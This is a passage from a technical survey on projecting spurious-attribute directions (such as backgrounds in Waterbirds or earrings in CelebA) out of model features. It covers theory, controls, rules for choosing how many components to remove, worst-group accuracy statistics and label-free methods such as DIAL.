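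The general theorem follows the same reasoning. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the directions that the training examples cover, and let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ for the test group. The model without $s$ assumes that the weights in all unseen directions are zero. The other model gives $s$ the weight

$$\hat w = \frac{\theta^\top \Pi \beta}{1 + \beta^\top \Pi \beta}$$

and so in effect assumes $\hat w\beta$ in the unseen directions. With $A = (I-\Pi)\Sigma(I-\Pi)$, the two errors are

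$$\text{without } s: \ \theta^\top A\,\theta, \qquad \text{with } s: \ (\theta - \hat w\beta)^\top A\,(\theta - \hat w\beta)$$

Multiplying out the second error shows that removal raises the error exactly when

$$\hat w^2\,\beta^\top A\,\beta \;<\; 2\hat w\,\beta^\top A\,\theta$$

Removing the spurious feature $s$ hurts if the target and $s$ are related in the unseen directions in the same way as in the training data and the model doesn't rely on $s$ too heavily. Because $A$ depends on the group, the same removal can help some groups and hurt others.

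Khani and Liang show that removal can raise the error even if different core features determine $y$ and $s$, and that making $y$ and $s$ independent in the training and test data doesn't guarantee an improvement. The effect depends on how the core features are distributed, which can't be determined from the labels alone.

They also show that removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. In their example with two spurious features, removing the second raises the weight on the first from 2/3 to 1. In a sweep over the number of removed components, deleting part of the background might therefore make a classifier rely more on the rest.

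### The image experiments

Khani and Liang tested this with small two-layer networks trained on 1,000 labelled images. In Double-MNIST, each picture showed two handwritten digits, and the task was to name the left one. The right digit usually matched the left. In CelebA, the task was to detect lipstick, with earrings as the spurious attribute. One network received the picture and the attribute's label, and the other received only the picture.

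| Dataset | Group | Share of images (%) | Accuracy with the attribute (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST | All | 100 | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| | Same digits | 90 | 96.6 | 94.8 |
| | Different digits | 10 | 53.4 | 64.1 |
| CelebA | All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| | Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| | Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| | Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
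| | Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |

Average accuracy fell by a point or less, but accuracy for people wearing both lipstick and earrings fell by almost 11 points. Worst-group accuracy rose in both datasets, by 10.7 points on Double-MNIST and 25.8 on CelebA. So despite the paper's title, someone who cares mainly about worst-group accuracy would have chosen to remove the components.

Another CelebA test is consistent with the result about several spurious features. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour as an extra input but kept earrings, accuracy on people wearing earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

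In these experiments, "removal" means withholding a label from the input, not projecting anything out of the network's features. The earrings were still visible in the photograph. The theorem also applies only when there are fewer training examples than features. A linear probe on all 4,795 Waterbirds training images has more examples than its 2,048 features, though a balanced draw of 532 images has fewer. On Double-MNIST, the gap between the two networks shrank as the training set grew.

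Unlabelled images can recover some of the loss too. Khani and Liang used the network with the attribute to label 50,000 more images, then trained a network without the attribute on those labels. Average accuracy returned to 92.7% on Double-MNIST and 83.2% on CelebA. But accuracy on different digits fell back from 64.1% to 56.7%, presumably because the new labels carried over some of the first network's mistakes.

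### Probes also take task features

The choice of directions to remove can add to the loss. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe for the spurious attribute may use task features even when the attribute's own features predict it perfectly. They assume that separate features encode the task and the attribute, and show that a max-margin probe will use the task features if these also separate the images closest to the probe's boundary by attribute.

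An invented case shows why. Let each image have a bird feature and a background feature:

| Image | Bird feature | Background feature |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −3 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | 3 |

The background feature alone separates water from land without error. A probe that used only this feature would need the weights $(0, 1)$ to classify every image correctly with a margin of 1. The weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ achieve the same margin with a smaller sum of squares, so the max-margin probe has these weights instead. Projecting out the probe's direction sends waterbirds on water and landbirds on land to the same point, $(0, 0)$. If these two groups make up 95% of the data, removing this one direction destroys the information about the bird for nearly every image, even though the background had its own feature.

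Kumar and colleagues call this mixing, and they prove that later rounds of INLP can't undo it.

To test the theory, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on examples that all had the same value of the spurious attribute, so using the attribute could not help the classifier. They kept its last layer fixed while INLP removed one direction after another. If INLP had removed only the attribute, accuracy should not have changed. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. On two collections of tweets, it fell below 60%. Accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

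Stopping INLP when task accuracy first drops can be too late, because earlier removals may already have made a clean classifier depend on the attribute. This happened on an artificial text dataset in which task and attribute agreed 80% of the time. Accuracy first dropped at the seventh removal, and by then changing only the attribute moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP started.

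All of these experiments used text. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any removal method based on a probe will have similar problems, but they tested only INLP and adversarial training. The Waterbirds results reported earlier suggest that INLP has similar problems with images, since it did slightly worse than standard training at a 90% correlation, while JSE did much better.

### Random directions as a control

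Accuracy may drop after deleting $k$ directions because those directions were useful for the task, or just because the classifier has $k$ fewer dimensions to use. The second effect can be estimated by deleting $k$ random directions instead and repeating this many times.

In the five-direction example, deleting the first two directions lowers average accuracy by 4.7 points. Deleting two at random lowers it by 2.3 points on average, so about half the loss comes from having fewer directions. Deleting the first two raises worst-group accuracy from 33% to 86%, while deleting a random pair raises it to only 41% on average.

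Deleting random directions is too weak a control when there are thousands of features. On average, $k$ random directions out of $d$ contain a share $k/d$ of any signal's squared length. For 20 directions out of 2,048, that is about 1%, so random deletion should do almost nothing, while deleting almost any 20 high-variance directions could do harm. Two stricter controls are running the same removal method on shuffled attribute labels and deleting directions with similar variance that were found without the labels.

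Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) ran all of these controls in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, using student records instead of images. A model forecasts a measure of each student's knowledge one step ahead, and the attribute divides the students into two groups. Their own method removes four directions related to the group difference. They left the rest of the model unchanged after each removal. The table gives the original model's mean squared error on new students, then how much each removal added to it. All figures are in thousandths and averaged over five splits of the data.

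| Dataset and attribute | Original error | Added by removing four lowest-variance | Four random | Four, shuffled labels | Four highest-variance | Four group directions | One direction (LEACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments, school performance | 7.4 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 29.7 | 46.9 | 50.1 | 47.9 |
| Eedi, financial disadvantage | 8.0 | 0.1 | 18.6 | 25.8 | 58.7 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| OULAD, deprived area | 3.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 30.7 | 28.9 | 24.8 |
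| OULAD, disability | 3.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 19.3 |
| OULAD, gender | 3.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 30.7 | 21.2 | 2.3 |

Deleting the four dimensions with the least variance changed almost nothing, so losing four dimensions is harmless in itself. Removing random directions did some damage, and removing the group directions did roughly three to four times as much. In 21 of the 25 splits, removing the group directions was worse than all 50 random draws. Removing directions chosen with shuffled labels did more damage than removing random ones but less than removing the group directions, so part of the damage comes from how the method picks directions, regardless of the labels.

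Principal-component removal, which uses no group labels, would delete the four highest-variance directions. Removing them reduced performance about as much as removing the group directions, or more. In these records, the leading directions evidently carry much of the model's information about a student's progress.

Comparing these increases with the original error somewhat overstates the practical harm. The knowledge measures are running averages that barely change from one step to the next, so the original model's error is tiny. Overall, the error after removal for OULAD's deprived-area groups was about 11 times the original, but it was only 1.7 times the original in weeks when a new score arrived.

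### Predicting the cost from the overlap

Hounzinhin and colleagues also derive the smallest possible cost of making a model's average prediction equal for both groups. For linear models, let $\hat y$ be the best prediction of the target and $\hat g$ the best prediction of the group, both from the same features. The minimum increase in mean squared error is

$$\text{Var}(\hat y)\;\text{corr}(\hat y, \hat g)^2$$

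The loss depends on how strongly the two predictions are correlated, and the correlation can be strong even when the features predict the group poorly. For disability, the features explained only 0.4% of the variation in group membership, but the correlation between the two predictions was 0.77, so making the group averages equal removes at least 59% of the prediction's variance. For gender, the correlation was 0.27, so the minimum loss is 7%. This explains why the loss from LEACE was small for gender and large for the other attributes. On ASSISTments, part of the correlation arises because Hounzinhin and colleagues defined the groups by how well each school's students did later on.

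This minimum applies to new data with the same correlation as the old. In the student records, the gap between groups is real, and a model that leaves it out makes worse forecasts. With Waterbirds, the same formula would give the minimum drop in performance on images with the training set's skew. People accept that drop to get better accuracy when the background stops predicting the bird, but the formula doesn't measure how much accuracy improves.

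Low overlap may explain a milder result from chest X-rays. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) removed information about patients' sex from image features and plotted the first two principal components. The distributions for men and women moved closer together, while those for patients with and without fluid around the lungs hardly changed. Comparing two components by eye could miss a loss in the others.

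### Published curves for image models

Few published curves show how removing more directions changes an image model's accuracy. For word vectors, *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) removed increasing numbers of principal components to reduce gender bias. A direct measure of the bias fell almost to zero after one component and stayed there. Scores on WEAT, a test of stereotyped associations, rose and fell as more components were removed, in a different pattern for each set of vectors. Distortion of the vectors increased steadily. The number of components to remove therefore depends heavily on the measure of bias.

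*Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis* (2023) illustrates with pictures the effect of removing 1, 2, 5 or 10 directions associated with attributes such as glasses or an open mouth from CelebA faces. Removing more directions made the two groups harder to tell apart, but the faces also lost other meaningful features until they looked "alien-like".

In face recognition, Öztürk and colleagues compared methods by how well the features still matched faces when a newly trained classifier could barely detect gender. With that classifier at no more than 52.5% accuracy, and at a fixed, low rate of false matches, their method accepted 82.4% of genuine matches and the best earlier method accepted 76.7%. They included two controls that ignore gender, one keeping the leading principal components and the other keeping random dimensions. They found only one earlier method, Multi-IVE, whose developers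 had made such a comparison, and there eliminating dimensions in random order had removed as much attribute information as choosing them by attribute. Without such a control, a sweep over the number of dimensions removed can't show whether it matters which ones are chosen.

A version of Dai and Joshi's CLIP study, *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024), allows a similar check on Waterbirds with one direction removed. For each image, it projected out the vector of either a random scene photograph or a random photograph with the same kind of background.

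| Vector projected out | ViT average (%) | ViT worst group (%) | ResNet average (%) | ResNet worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 35.7 | 92.9 | 36.1 |
| Any scene | 90.6 | 42.7 | 90.7 | 48.3 |
| Same kind of background | 87.5 | 57.9 | 81.7 | 71.3 |

The arbitrary scene gave about a third of the worst-group gain that the matching background gave. It did not lower the ViT's average accuracy, but it lowered the ResNet's by 2.2 points, compared with 11.2 for the matching background. Most of the gain and the loss therefore came from using the matching background. However, an arbitrary scene may well share grass, trees or water with the image, so it is not equivalent to a random direction.

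The test on body-worn camera footage described earlier comes closest to a full curve of performance against the number of leading components removed. Macro-F1 was highest after 30 removals, but the peak was much flatter than in the five-direction example. The test measured accuracy over activities and had no spurious attribute or worst group. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Holstege and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation instead of the number of directions, so we can't tell from their results where worst-group accuracy would peak as more directions are removed.

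## How to choose the number of components

Because there are so few published curves, anyone who deletes components has to choose the cut-off $k$ on their own data. Some of the usual rules come from statistics, where people use them to decide how many components to keep. These rules count the components that stand out from noise, so using them to decide how many to delete only makes sense if the components that stand out are unwanted.

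| Rule | What it measures | Labels needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count, such as one per 100 features | Nothing in the data | None | The right number varies between networks and tasks |
| Share of explained variance | How much variance the leading components hold | None | Bird and background can both have high variance |
| Bend in the eigenvalue curve | Where the variances stop falling steeply | None | As above, and a curve can have several bends or none |
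| Parallel analysis | Whether a component has more variance than in shuffled data | None | Counts useful components too, and counts more of them in larger datasets |
| Signal-to-spike ratio | The gap between classes along a component, relative to its variance | Class | Keeps a background that predicts the class |
| Probe falling to chance | Whether a linear classifier can still predict the background | Attribute | Can continue until the bird information is gone |
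| Statistical test on each direction | Whether a direction predicts the background better than the bird | Class and attribute | Rare groups are small, and many tests give false alarms |
| Inspection by a person or model | What a component appears to respond to | None per image, but someone must define "spurious" | Misses components outside the shortlist and misjudges mixed ones |
| Neutrality between captions | Whether images match two opposite captions equally well | Names of the attribute's values | Ignores the bird |
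| Worst-group validation accuracy | Accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst | Class and attribute, for validation images | Very noisy when that group is small |

### Explained variance and the bend in the curve

The variances along the components, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The explained-variance rule sets a share $\rho$, such as 90%, and counts components until they hold that share of the total. Tembine (2026), in *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis*, defines the count as the smallest $r$ for which

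$$\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r \;\ge\; \rho\,(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d)$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The formula contains no labels. If five components have variances of 50, 25, 15, 6 and 4, a 90% rule picks the first three, whether they carry the background, the bird or the brightness of the photograph. Changing the task from recognising birds to recognising backgrounds would leave the count at three, although different components would then be worth deleting. In the fine-tuned networks described earlier, a 99% rule would pick about four components, and those four were enough to reach 89% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group.

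Tembine argues that keeping only the leading components can retain more than 99.9999% of the variance and still lose all information about a rare class. Rare groups contribute little variance even when a feature identifies them perfectly. For example, a feature that equals 1 for the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, and 0 for all other images, has a variance of only 0.012. If the only other component represents the background and has a variance of 10, this feature accounts for about 0.1% of the total. Compressing the features before looking for directions to delete could therefore discard the information that distinguishes the rare groups.

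In 1966, the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed plotting the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and counting the components before the curve levels off. Different people can get different counts from the same plot. With eigenvalues of 40, 12, 9, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.7, the curve drops sharply after the first component and again after the third, so both one and three are reasonable answers.

### Parallel analysis

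Parallel analysis replaces the judgement by eye with a comparison against shuffled data. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) calls it one of the most popular methods for choosing the number of factors, which are hidden variables that several measured features share. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) gives a version that works as follows:

1. Put the features in a matrix with one row per image and one column per feature. Subtract each column's mean and compute the eigenvalues.
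2. Shuffle each column separately. Each feature keeps its values, and therefore its variance, but the numbers in a row no longer come from the same image. This destroys the correlations between features.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix. Do this for 19 independent shuffles.
4. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the largest one from each shuffle. If it exceeds all 19, count the first component.
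5. Repeat the comparison for the second eigenvalue, the third and so on, and stop at the first failure.

If the features were unrelated, the real data would be equivalent to a twentieth shuffle, so the first component would pass by chance about one time in 20. Other versions compare the real eigenvalue with the median or the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses parallel analysis with the 95th percentile to estimate how many factors explain AI models' scores on six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, so the Kaiser criterion, an older rule that keeps every eigenvalue above 1, would have kept it. Parallel analysis rejected it because the 95th percentile from 10,000 shuffles was 1.92.

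Deleting the components that parallel analysis counts can do harm, as the two-feature example shows. Its real eigenvalues are 5.84 and 1.16. Shuffling removes the covariance between the features and leaves eigenvalues of 5 and 2. With unlimited data, the first component passes and the second fails, so $k = 1$. But deleting that first component reversed the background's influence and cut accuracy on matching images to 52%. Parallel analysis detects correlation between features, and here that correlation came from the spurious correlation between bird and background. If bird and background had been unrelated, the real and shuffled eigenvalues would have been equal and no component would have passed.

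The count also depends on the number of images. If all $d$ features have a variance of 1, the largest eigenvalue of shuffled data is roughly $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$ for $n$ images. With 2,048 features, this eigenvalue is about 2.7 for the Waterbirds training set and 1.2 for CelebA's. A leading component with a variance of 2 would therefore be counted in CelebA but not in Waterbirds, regardless of what it encoded.

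Very strong components can also hide weaker ones, a problem called shadowing. Shuffling preserves each feature's variance, including the part from a strong component, so that component can raise the shuffled eigenvalues above those of weaker components. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) notes that existing versions of the method are sensitive to large signals, and describes a remedy called deflation, which removes each component from the data before testing the next. Shadowing seems likely in a fine-tuned network where four components hold nearly all the variance.

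### The signal-to-spike ratio

*Asymptotic Properties of Support Vector Machines in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (Nakayama, 2026) proposes a rule that uses class labels. The rule is for support vector machines (max-margin classifiers) trained on far fewer examples than features. A spike is a component that holds a substantial share of the total variance, however many features there are.

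Spikes can raise the error rate even if they carry no information about the class. In one simulation, with 20,000 features and one training example per class, the error rate rose from 1.2% to 25.2% as an irrelevant spike's share of the variance grew from 10% to 80%. More data reduced the harm: in another simulation, where a spike held 80% of the variance, the sum of the two classes' error rates fell from 26.8% with two examples per class to almost zero with ten.

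For a component with direction $h$, the signal-to-spike ratio is

$$\eta = \frac{(h^\top \mu)^2}{\lambda}$$

where $\mu$ is the difference between the two class means and $\lambda$ is the variance along $h$ within a class. The numerator is the squared gap between the classes along the component. If the values follow a normal distribution, a classifier that uses only this component has an error rate of at least $\Phi(-\sqrt{\eta}/2)$. That is 31% for a ratio of 1, 16% for a ratio of 4 and 2% for a ratio of 16.

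Nakayama's conditions describe what happens as the number of features grows:

- if $\eta$ grows without limit, keep the component, because it can classify almost perfectly by itself
- if $\eta$ stays bounded, remove the component.

A real dataset gives a single value of $\eta$, so the procedure removes spikes whose ratio is at most a threshold such as $\log d$. For 2,048 features, the threshold is 7.6, which corresponds to an error rate of about 8%. The procedure would therefore remove a spike that classified 90% of images correctly by itself.

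The support for this rule is fairly weak. Nakayama only outlines the proof of the two conditions. The paper also assumes that the squared distance between the class means grows no faster than the total variance. Under that assumption, every spike's ratio stays bounded, so with enough features the rule removes all the spikes. The simulations don't test the selection, because they assume a single spike unrelated to the class.

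Even in those simulations, removing the spike was not consistently better than keeping it and correcting the classifier's constant term. The summed error rates below are for 12 training examples in one class and six in the other.

| Spike's share of variance | Spike removed (%) | Spike kept, constant corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.7 | 16.0 |
| 50% | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Spurious correlations cause a more basic problem, because the background then differs between the classes too. These are the ratios in the two-feature example:

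| Data | Feature | Squared class gap | Variance within a class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% skew | Bird | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| | Background | 12.96 | 1.76 | 7.4 |
| Balanced groups | Bird | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| | Background | 0 | 5 | 0 |

On the skewed data, any threshold that keeps the bird components also keeps the background components. Balancing the groups corrects the order but requires attribute labels. Without them, the ratio can identify strong components that are irrelevant to the class label, but not spurious ones.

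### Probes and tests on single directions

If the images are labeled with the spurious attribute, such as the background, one can remove directions until a probe can't predict that attribute from the features. The number removed depends heavily on the method. For a two-valued attribute, LEACE needs to remove only one direction, while INLP may need to remove dozens.

When a background probe is used to decide how many components to remove, the answer also depends on the images used for the probe. In the five-direction sweep, worst-group accuracy peaked after two removals, and the third removed the last of the background signal. At that point, a probe on balanced images would be at chance. On images with the 95% skew, it would still predict the background correctly 79% of the time, because the remaining directions identify the bird and the bird predicts the background. Someone who kept removing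 directions until this probe fell to chance would remove all five. Measuring the probe's accuracy separately within each class avoids this.

JSE's tests stop earlier because they also measure how well a direction predicts the bird. Running such a test on every principal component at the 5% level and deleting those that pass would remove about 100 of the 2,048 components even if none carried any background information. A stricter level reduces these false alarms but misses weak background directions.

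Inspection avoids an explicit choice of $k$, which is simply the number of components that the person or language model marks.

### A validation sweep

If the validation images have group labels, one can measure worst-group accuracy directly at each cut-off. A full sweep has seven steps:

1. Divide the images into training, validation and test sets. Before looking at any results, fix the values of $k$ to try (for example 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32), the way to set the classifier's penalty, and the rule for choosing $k$.
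2. Compute the mean and the principal components from the training images only. Otherwise the validation and test images influence the directions, and the results may look better than they would on new data.
3. For each $k$, project the first $k$ components out of all three sets and refit the classifier on the projected training features. Refit in the same way at $k = 0$.
4. Record how many validation images the classifier gets right in every group, as well as its average accuracy.
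5. Train a new probe to predict the background from the projected training features. Measure it on the validation images, both overall and within each class.
6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random directions. Add a stricter control, such as $k$ components drawn at random from the leading 100. Use at least 20 draws for each $k$.
7. Choose $k$, then run the test set once, for that $k$ and for $k = 0$.

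Fine-tuning the network on the same training images may make its features separate the classes more cleanly for those images than for new ones. It is therefore safer to hold some images back from fine-tuning and use them for steps 2 and 3.

The results for each group matter because removal can change which group does worst, as LEACE did on Waterbirds. Such a change suggests that the removal has reversed the background's influence.

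The final test should also include DFR, which refits the last layer on balanced groups. The labels used to validate the sweep are enough to run DFR, so deleting components is worthwhile only if it has some advantage over DFR.

### How precise is worst-group accuracy?

If a classifier has a true accuracy of $p$ on a group, its measured accuracy on $n$ images from that group has a standard error of

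$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The usual Waterbirds validation set has 133 images in each of its two waterbird groups. At 80% accuracy on one of these groups, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 133}$, or 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 87%.

| Group | Images | Standard error at 80% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land, skewed validation set from the whitening study | 13 | 11.1 |
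| Waterbirds on land, usual validation set | 133 | 3.5 |
| Blond men, CelebA validation set | 182 | 3.0 |
| Waterbirds on land, test set | 642 | 1.6 |

Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,600 images in the group.

Comparing two values of $k$ on the same images is somewhat more precise, because both classifiers get most of the same images right. Only the images on which they disagree matter. If changing $k$ corrects $b$ images and spoils $c$ others, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

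$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For example, suppose the classifier gets 106 of the 133 images right at $k = 2$ and 110 at $k = 3$, because it corrects seven errors and makes three new ones. The difference is 3.0 points with a standard error of 2.4, so it could easily be due to chance. If the same difference came from 40 changed results instead of ten, the standard error would be 4.7 points.

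Choosing the highest of several noisy accuracies tends to overstate the true accuracy. If ten values of $k$ all had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would average about 85%. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring values of $k$ share most of their predictions, but it is the reason for testing on separate images in step 7. Taking the lowest accuracy among several groups tends to understate the true accuracy. If both waterbird groups have a true accuracy of 80%, the lower of the two measured accuracies averages about 78%.

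Results also vary between training runs. Holstege and colleagues (2024) averaged JSE's worst-group accuracy over five runs and reported standard errors of 0.3 to 0.8 points on Waterbirds and 0.6 to 1.5 on CelebA. The standard deviation between single runs is about 2.2 times as large, or up to 3.4 points. Averaging over more runs reduces this variation, but if every run uses the same validation images, it doesn't reduce the error from having few images in a group.

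### The smallest cut-off within one standard error

When several cut-offs are nearly tied, a common convention is to choose the simplest option whose result is within one standard error of the best. Here that means the smallest $k$. In this invented sweep, the worst group has 133 images at every cut-off:

| $k$ | Correct | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 62.4 |
| 1 | 97 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 106 | 79.7 |
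| 3 | 110 | 82.7 |
| 4 | 112 | 84.2 |
| 8 | 109 | 82.0 |
| 16 | 101 | 75.9 |

The best result is 84.2%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so any cut-off that scores above 81.0% qualifies. The smallest qualifying cut-off is $k = 3$. The rule would have chosen 2 if two more images had been classified correctly at $k = 2$, so the choice is still uncertain. The rule settles near-ties in favour of deleting fewer components, which is sensible because every removal risks losing information about the bird. If $k = 0$ qualifies, there is no good case for deleting anything.

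Someone who mainly wants to hide the attribute should break ties by removing more components, because leaving too much of the attribute in the features is the worse mistake for them.

### Partial removal

It is also possible to shrink a component without deleting it. With a removal strength $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the formula becomes

$$z' = z - \tau\,VV^\top z$$

A strength of 1 is the ordinary projection, and a strength of 0 changes nothing.

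Partial removal can avoid overcorrection. In the two-feature example, suppose we keep the original least-squares classifier and shrink the first principal component:

| Strength | Bird matches background | Bird conflicts with background |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 45% |
| 0.84 | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 52% | 96% |

At a removal strength of about 0.84, the background's remaining influence cancels out exactly, and the classifier does as well as one that uses only the bird feature. But finding that strength requires group labels, because average accuracy on skewed data is highest with no removal.

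Refitting the classifier without a penalty on its weights would undo partial removal completely, because the new classifier can give a shrunken component a larger weight. A penalty on squared weights discourages this. For example, a removal strength of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the component, so the classifier needs ten times the weight to get the same effect from it, and the penalty on that weight is 100 times as large.

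The extra setting also makes the best score in the sweep less reliable, because ten cut-offs and five strengths give 50 combinations. If every combination had a true score of 80%, with independent errors, the best measured score would be almost eight points too high, compared with five points for ten cut-offs alone.

### Choosing without group labels

Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor substitute for worst-group accuracy if the validation images have the same skew as the training images. In the five-direction sweep, average accuracy fell with every removal, so selecting $k$ by this measure would give $k = 0$.

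Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, use captions instead. Their method, DIAL, works on models such as CLIP and relies on a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a feature vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, ideally with one recognisable concept per direction. DIAL has five steps:

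1. Use captions to sort the images by the spurious attribute, for example into men and women.
2. Score each autoencoder direction. The score is the difference in its average activation between images with and without the attribute, multiplied by the cosine similarity between the direction and the attribute's caption.
3. Rank the directions by the size of their scores, and select the smallest set that holds a fraction $\alpha$ of the total.
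4. Drop the selected directions that fit the rest of the set least well, and find the subspace that the others span.
5. Remove that subspace with strength $\tau$, but only from images that the attribute has probably affected. These are images whose predicted class disagrees with the nearest class average or with their nearest neighbours.

The fraction $\alpha$ is a share of association with the attribute, not of explained variance, so it depends on the background. Yalavarthi and colleagues found that using $\alpha$ worked better than removing a fixed number of directions.

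To choose $\alpha$ and $\tau$, DIAL tries a grid of values and picks the combination with the lowest

$$D = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\big|\cos(e_i', t_1) - \cos(e_i', t_2)\big|$$

Here $M$ is the set of affected images, $e_i'$ is the vector of image $i$ after removal, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the vectors of two opposite captions, such as "male" and "female". A low value means the images match both captions about equally well.

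DIAL requires someone to name the attribute's values, but a variant called DIAL+ doesn't. DIAL+ tests the directions by deleting them one at a time, then removes those whose deletion most often changes the predicted class of the affected images. The table gives the settings for DIAL and the worst-group accuracy of both versions. The ISIC dataset contains photographs of skin lesions, and the COVID-19 dataset contains chest X-rays.

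| Dataset and model | $\alpha$ | $\tau$ | Original (%) | DIAL (%) | DIAL+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 78.9 | 83.5 | 83.4 |
| CelebA, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 41.4 | 52.8 | 42.3 |
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 31.9 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 0.10 | 0.2 | 42.2 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
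| COVID-19, BiomedCLIP | 0.60 | 0.4 | 44.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 |

The search always resulted in partial removal, with strengths from 0.2 to 0.9. Most of the gains are large, but DIAL+ barely helped the smaller CLIP model on Waterbirds. The COVID-19 percentages match 13 and 14 images out of 29, so the gain there may come from a single image. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, DIAL lowered average accuracy by only 1.1 points.

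In one case, Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, removing components only from the affected images rather than from all images raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 69.2%.

The selection score doesn't measure whether the features still identify the bird, so a setting that also removed information about the bird could score well. The search also varies the rule for which images count as affected, so it compares averages over different sets of images. A rule that selected images already neutral between the two captions would have an advantage. The search uses no group labels, but Yalavarthi and colleagues used different search ranges for different datasets and models, so someone with a new dataset would still have to choose the ranges.

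Another option is to label the backgrounds of a few images. A random sample of 500 images from the Waterbirds training set would include only about six waterbirds on land. Labelling 500 waterbirds instead would yield about 25 on land, which gives a standard error of eight points if accuracy on that group is 80%. Labelling all 1,113 waterbirds would yield 56 and reduce the standard error to 5.3 points. These images would also have to stay out of training.

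Pasting objects onto random backgrounds can produce groups of any size, although the composites may differ from real photographs. If neither option is practical, whitening avoids the need to choose a number of components because it has no cut-off.
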